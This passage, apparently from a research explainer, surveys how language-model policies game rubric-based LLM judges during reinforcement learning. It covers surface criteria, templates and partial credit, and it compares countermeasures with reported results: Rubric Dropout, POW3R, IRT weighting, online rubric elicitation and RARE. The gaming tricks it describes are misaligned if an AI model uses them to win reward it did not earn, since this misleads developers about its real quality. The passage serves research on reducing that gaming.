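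The attack is also stricter than real gaming, because it counts only if the answer meets every criterion, while a policy can raise its reward one undeserved point at a time. A repair therefore only has to make the bad answer fail one criterion. With four or five criteria of equal weight, that answer would still get 75% to 80% of the reward.

The same model plays every role except the judge, working from the question alone. If it doesn't know that two forecasts define the market differently, it can't write or confirm an attack based on that difference. For research reports, it would make sense to give the attacker the evidence from a DeepRubric tree, but no one seems to have tried this.

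### Rewriting the market-size rubric

Three of the five criteria in the market-size example are surface requirements. They could become:

| Surface criterion | Substantive criterion |
|---|---|
| Presents the estimates in a table | Says what each estimate includes, and how much of the gap between them comes from these definitions |
| Cites at least five sources | The cited source supports each figure that the conclusion depends on, and at least two of the sources did their own research |
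| Gives a quantified range | Says what the range represents, derives both ends from sourced inputs, and explains whether the inputs rise and fall together |

Each new criterion has several parts, and a judge may award the points when only some of them are met. About a third of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified went to answers that met only part of a criterion. A developer could have the judge mark each part separately and have a program award the points only if every part passes. A policy then couldn't earn the points by saying what the range represents but skipping the derivation. But early in training, none of the sampled reports may pass every part, and the criterion would then have no effect.

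A program can detect a table with almost no computation. To check what four estimates include, a judge has to read four pages per report, or about 1,000 pages per training step at DR Tulu's scale of 256 reports. Reports on the same question will often cite the same forecasts, so a developer could avoid much of this reading by storing each page's definition the first time it is read. A policy could still game the new criterion by choosing only forecasts that define the market in the same way. It would then have no differences to explain, and the reader would never learn of the forecast that defines the market differently. A criterion that names that forecast would prevent this, but somebody has to find the forecast before training.

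The citation criterion takes more work to check per report. If the conclusion depends on six figures, the judge has about 1,500 passages to check at each step, compared with roughly 9,000 if it checked every citation. The judge should choose which figures matter, because a policy that marks its own key figures can mark the safest ones. To find out whether a source did its own research, the judge may have to trace a press release back to a paywalled report. An agent can still pass by copying sentences from its sources, or by stating so few figures that there is little to check.

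Once a model has extracted the inputs, a program can recompute the range, so most of the effort goes into reading the sources for those inputs. The explanation of how the inputs move together is the easiest part to fake. "Prices and sales may be related" sounds relevant but doesn't change the calculation, so the judge should check that the calculation follows the explanation. Even then, a policy could work backwards from a range it had already chosen.

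## Changing the criteria during training

A rewritten criterion usually stays the same for the whole training run. Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different team from the one behind RubricArmor) argue that this makes it a stable target. If a judge accepts a tidy bulleted summary as proof that an answer is "well-organized", and the policy discovers this, every later training step reinforces the summary. Many rubrics share such generic criteria, so the same trick earns reward on thousands of questions. If the criterion counted only some of the time, the trick would earn reward less reliably, and the policy might learn more from the rest of the rubric.

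### Ignoring criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which the team introduced in August 2026, ignores a randomly chosen share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If the share is half, a rubric with 30 criteria might use one set of 15 the first time its question comes up and a different 15 the next. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still marks the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation uses every criterion.

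All the answers to a question have to face the same selection. Suppose two sampled reports on the home-battery market are identical. Each gives a range (weight 2) and explains what drives it (weight 3), but has no table (weight 2) and too few citations (weight 2). If the program drew a separate selection for each copy, this could happen:

| | Criteria that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Range, explanation, table | 5/7 |
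| Second copy | Range, table, citations | 2/6 |

If these two copies were the only answers in the group, GRPO would give the first an advantage of +1 and the second −1, although their text is the same. If both are graded on the same selection of criteria, they tie. The program therefore derives the selection from the question's ID and the step number, so that all answers in the group share it. The remaining criteria then also have the same total weight for every answer, so GRPO cancels that weight out.

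Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect dropout to weaken shortcuts. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark, let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the criterion counts and 0 if not. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over its group is $u = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_k$. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

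$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

For example, suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. When a random half of the criteria is dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead has a variance of 4 and disappears half the time, while the second has a variance of 1 and disappears only one time in 16. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should be slower to learn whatever produced the first lead.

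Yang and colleagues call this "motivating intuition" and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also depends on the selection. In simple cases the division strengthens the effect. If half the answers in a group share a lead on one criterion and are otherwise equal to the rest, selection lowers their average advantage from 1 to 0.5. If they share a lead on four criteria, selection lowers it only to about 0.94.

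The bigger weakness is that the argument separates advantages on a few criteria from advantages on many, and a shortcut can satisfy many criteria. A real explanation of what drives a forecast might meet one criterion, while a page of numbered headings meets five. Dropout would then slow the model's learning to explain forecasts more than its learning to add headings.

### When criteria repeat each other

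A shortcut can become broad when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, three criteria concern the upper age limit. One requires the answer to note that the injury is very rare after age seven, another requires it to explain why the injury declines after five, and the third requires a separate section on the limit. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), or 10% if it drops exactly 8 of the rubric's 16 criteria. The rest of the time, at least one of them still rewards the policy for writing about the age limit.

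Block dropout puts such criteria into groups before training and then keeps or drops each group as a unit, so the three disappear together half the time. A program forms the groups by comparing the wording of the criteria, which doesn't always work well. In the rubric for the die question, it grouped the criterion for listing the six possible outcomes with the one for using correct terminology.

### What dropout changed

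Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, without search. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) marked the policy's answers to questions from the hard part of HealthBench or from ResearchQA. The rubrics for these questions shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

Without dropout, the reference judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising and reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44.

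The table gives the reference judge's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | Half dropped, peak | Half dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
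| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping half the criteria raised the late score by about 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropping 30% worked better for the 4B model in science (47.0) and the 1.7B model in medicine (18.0). The training reward hardly changed. On medical questions the 8B model's late reward was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with it, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the improvement in score.

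The science gains from dropout were largest on criteria that need some substance. At step 600, the 8B model met 55.9% of comparison criteria with half of the criteria dropped, and 41.9% without dropout. For limitations, it met 64.8% with dropout and 52.4% without. The gap was smaller for examples, at 63.4% and 59.5%. This is some evidence against the worry that dropout mostly slows the learning of real content. With dropout, the policy's answers also stayed more varied instead of turning into templates.

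Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. The two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so dropout gained three points in one run and nothing in the other. The 2-point medical gain at 8B could easily be chance, though the 7-point science gain is less likely to be.

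The same problem affects block dropout, which beat independent dropout in both subjects at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy, which was trained twice with each method. The comparison uses the later runs, but in the earlier runs independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. The other five gains are small but still suggest that grouping helps, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

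There is also no clear best share of criteria to drop. For the 8B medical policy, late scores were 28.7 with 20% dropped, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. The variance formula also peaks at one half, but the score differences are too small for the match to mean much. Yang and colleagues suspect that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that matters.

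### Stopping early instead

Criteria dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. By step 600, the 8B model's science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer could instead keep the checkpoint from the peak.

By the scores in the table, stopping at the peak works better than dropout. In all six rows, the peak score without dropout is higher than the late score with it. For the 8B model in science, stopping at the peak gains 17 points over continuing to train, while dropout gains 7. If training stops at the peak either way, dropout adds 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science.

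The peak scores are slightly inflated, because each is the highest of about 30 evaluations, and the same questions were used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. A developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and measure it on another. But this selection effect is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference between 67.5 and 57.4.

Early stopping needs a signal that shows when quality has peaked. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could provide one. It costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but should cost less overall because it marks far fewer answers. The science run covered its 29,418 questions about 1.3 times in 600 steps, with 16 answers each, so the training judge marked roughly 20,000 answers between evaluations, while the reference judge marked 703. The self-internalization gap is another possible signal and doesn't require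 a judge.

Stopping training also has limits. If the reference judge shares the training judge's errors, its score may never start to fall. Different abilities may also peak at different times, so one stopping point can be too late for comparisons and too early for another ability. Stopping also prevents the model from learning anything more, even from a sounder reward.

Dropout is therefore most useful for protecting against stopping too late, and a developer can combine it with early stopping. To test whether dropout merely delays the decline, Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data and compared checkpoints at which the training judge gave the same amount of undeserved credit. After the first pass, the policy with half the criteria dropped scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher in medicine and an average of 1.6 points higher in science. This suggests that dropout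 does more than slow training, though there was again only one run of each kind.

### Favouring criteria that separate the answers

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, started from a different problem, that a policy learns nothing from much of a fixed rubric. They sampled answers from two models before training and found that 17–26% of the criteria were met by every answer to a question and another 20–33% by none. Only the remaining half could affect a GRPO update. The importance people had assigned to a criterion was almost unrelated to whether some answers met it and others didn't.

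The POW3R method multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, depending on how much its marks vary. In the earlier example of eight home-battery reports, it would raise the weight of the criterion on subsidies, which half the reports met, relative to the one on market definitions, which only one met. It smooths the factors over successive visits to a question and does not change the total weight of each category, such as accuracy or completeness.

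In the POW3R paper's tests on hard HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 with POW3R, 30.5 with fixed weights balanced across categories and 29.6 with ordinary weights. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 31.5, 30.7 and 29.9. All are averages over three runs. In a test with images, POW3R needed 2.5 to 3.5 times fewer steps than ordinary weights to reach a given score. But the policies were trained and tested on the same kind of rubric, and the training and final judges were closely related models, so the results are weak evidence about gaming.

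Yang and colleagues tried POW3R on their medical questions, and it did worse than no intervention. It scored 27.0 late in training, against 28.2 with ordinary weights, although the peak scores were almost the same (31.0 against 31.2). The training judge also gave undeserved credit on more of the criteria (42.2% against 40.4%). They suggest that reweighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Tyagi and colleagues had themselves warned that any consistent bias in the judge would carry over into the weights.

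This differed somewhat from the published method because the medical rubrics have no categories and Yang and colleagues left out the smoothing. When each category has a fixed total weight, taking weight from a criterion on which every answer gets the same mark gives more influence to the others in its category. Without categories, that effect cancels out, leaving only a preference for criteria that split the answers evenly.

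The 1.2-point deficit is also smaller than the difference between the two 4B dropout runs. POW3R did better in Tyagi and colleagues' own tests, but they also trained with a newer judge, GPT-5.4-nano, which marked one criterion at a time. Reweighting may help with a good judge and hurt with one that is easy to fool, but neither team compared training judges of different quality.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead weights criteria using an idea from exam statistics, where a good question is one that strong students usually get right and weak ones usually get wrong. The method estimates each answer's overall quality from the whole pattern of marks and gives more weight to criteria that track that quality. A criterion that splits the answers evenly but is unrelated to the other marks would count for less than under POW3R. The method raised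 a 4B model's average score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. It might not catch a broad shortcut, though. If a template meets five criteria at once, their marks will agree and look like evidence of quality.

### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Dropout and reweighting use only the criteria already in the rubric, so they can't cover anything the rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria during training. For each question, a language model compares eight of the policy's answers with eight from an earlier version of the policy, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into about eight new criteria to add to the original human-written ones.

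Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky, so it gives full marks both to an answer that adds a useful remark (the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide) and to one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the two answers can reveal that difference. Some of the new criteria were meant to counter gaming, such as one requiring the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

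They support the method with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the update direction that the true reward would give and $g_R$ the one that the rubric gives. If $w_I$ contains the weights of the criteria missing from the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion makes $\|w_I\|_1$ smaller, which lowers the limit on how far the rubric's update can be from the right one. The result doesn't cover judge error, because it assumes that the judge marks correctly. It also assumes that each new criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight.

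The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| With criteria added from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| With criteria added from comparisons | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but didn't raise the length-corrected one, so the gain may have come mostly from longer answers. Adding criteria from comparisons brought a smaller but real improvement of 2.4 points. Rezaei and colleagues didn't track a reference judge during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much gaming the new criteria prevented.

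*RubricArmor* raises the further objection that methods like this respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so a criterion against a trick can be added only after the policy has used it. If both answers in a comparison contain the trick, the comparison may not reveal it.

### Replacing only what no longer helps

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) changes less of the rubric. It looks for saturated criteria, those on which all eight sampled answers get full marks. A language model replaces up to three of them with criteria based on remaining differences between the answers. The judge marks the same eight answers on the new criteria before the policy is updated, and all other criteria and marks stay the same. Criteria that all the answers fail are also kept, because they may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

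Saturation does seem to be the usual reason a rubric stops being useful for training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the answers to a question had the same score, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion.

Tian and colleagues tested RARE mainly on video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the elements the user asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. A script in which the ghost represented a fear of failure, but which didn't account for the supernatural events, then scored zero.

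They compared three kinds of replacement with a fixed rubric for each question. The scores are out of 100 and average four training runs:

| Rubric during training | Script quality |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| New criteria reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| New criteria of both kinds | 74.63 |
| New criteria penalise an observed flaw | 75.80 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |

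Targeting flaws gained 3.82 points and produced criteria that lasted longer. By the second pass through the data, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5% of the flaw-based criteria, compared with 34.1% of those that rewarded a quality. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and gave the final scores, which might have favoured the method, but people agreed with the result. Five PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script, and the majority preferred RARE's in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

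A policy could go back to ignoring a requirement once its criterion is removed. Tian and colleagues checked for this by marking new scripts against the old criteria. Performance had slipped a little by the end of training. The scripts still earned 95.7% of the available marks, but all eight got full marks in only 66% of cases, compared with 100% when the criteria were replaced.

RARE doesn't establish that it reduces gaming, because saturation can have two causes. All eight reports may explain what drives a forecast, or all eight may use the phrase "various market factors" and the judge may accept it. In the second case, RARE would remove a criterion that the policy had never met. A replacement that targets vague explanations would fix this, but with any other replacement, the rubric would no longer require an explanation.

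### Why spread might help in one method and hurt in another

DR Tulu also favours criteria with a high spread of marks, and its evolving criteria raised benchmark scores by up to 2 points. In the test by Yang and colleagues, favouring spread lowered the score. No published experiment isolates DR Tulu's selection rule, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. DR Tulu's gain came from the whole procedure, including the new criteria, and might have been as large if the program had kept five of them at random. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the adapted version used the same selection rule and did slightly worse than fixed rubrics on a task without search.

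If the selection rule does help DR Tulu, the most likely reason is that it chooses among newly written criteria, some of which penalise faults in the current answers, though this is conjecture. If half the reports copy their sources word for word, a criterion against copying has the highest possible spread, and favouring it pushes the policy away from copying. In a fixed rubric, a criterion that the policy is learning to game also reaches its highest spread when about half the answers use the trick, so POW3R gives it extra weight just as the trick is becoming more common.

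A test of the conjecture would train some policies on fixed criteria and others on newly written ones. Within each group, the program would choose criteria by spread for some policies and at random for the rest, with the same number of criteria and the same judge throughout. The conjecture would have some support if, over several runs of each combination, choosing by spread hurt with fixed criteria and helped with new ones.
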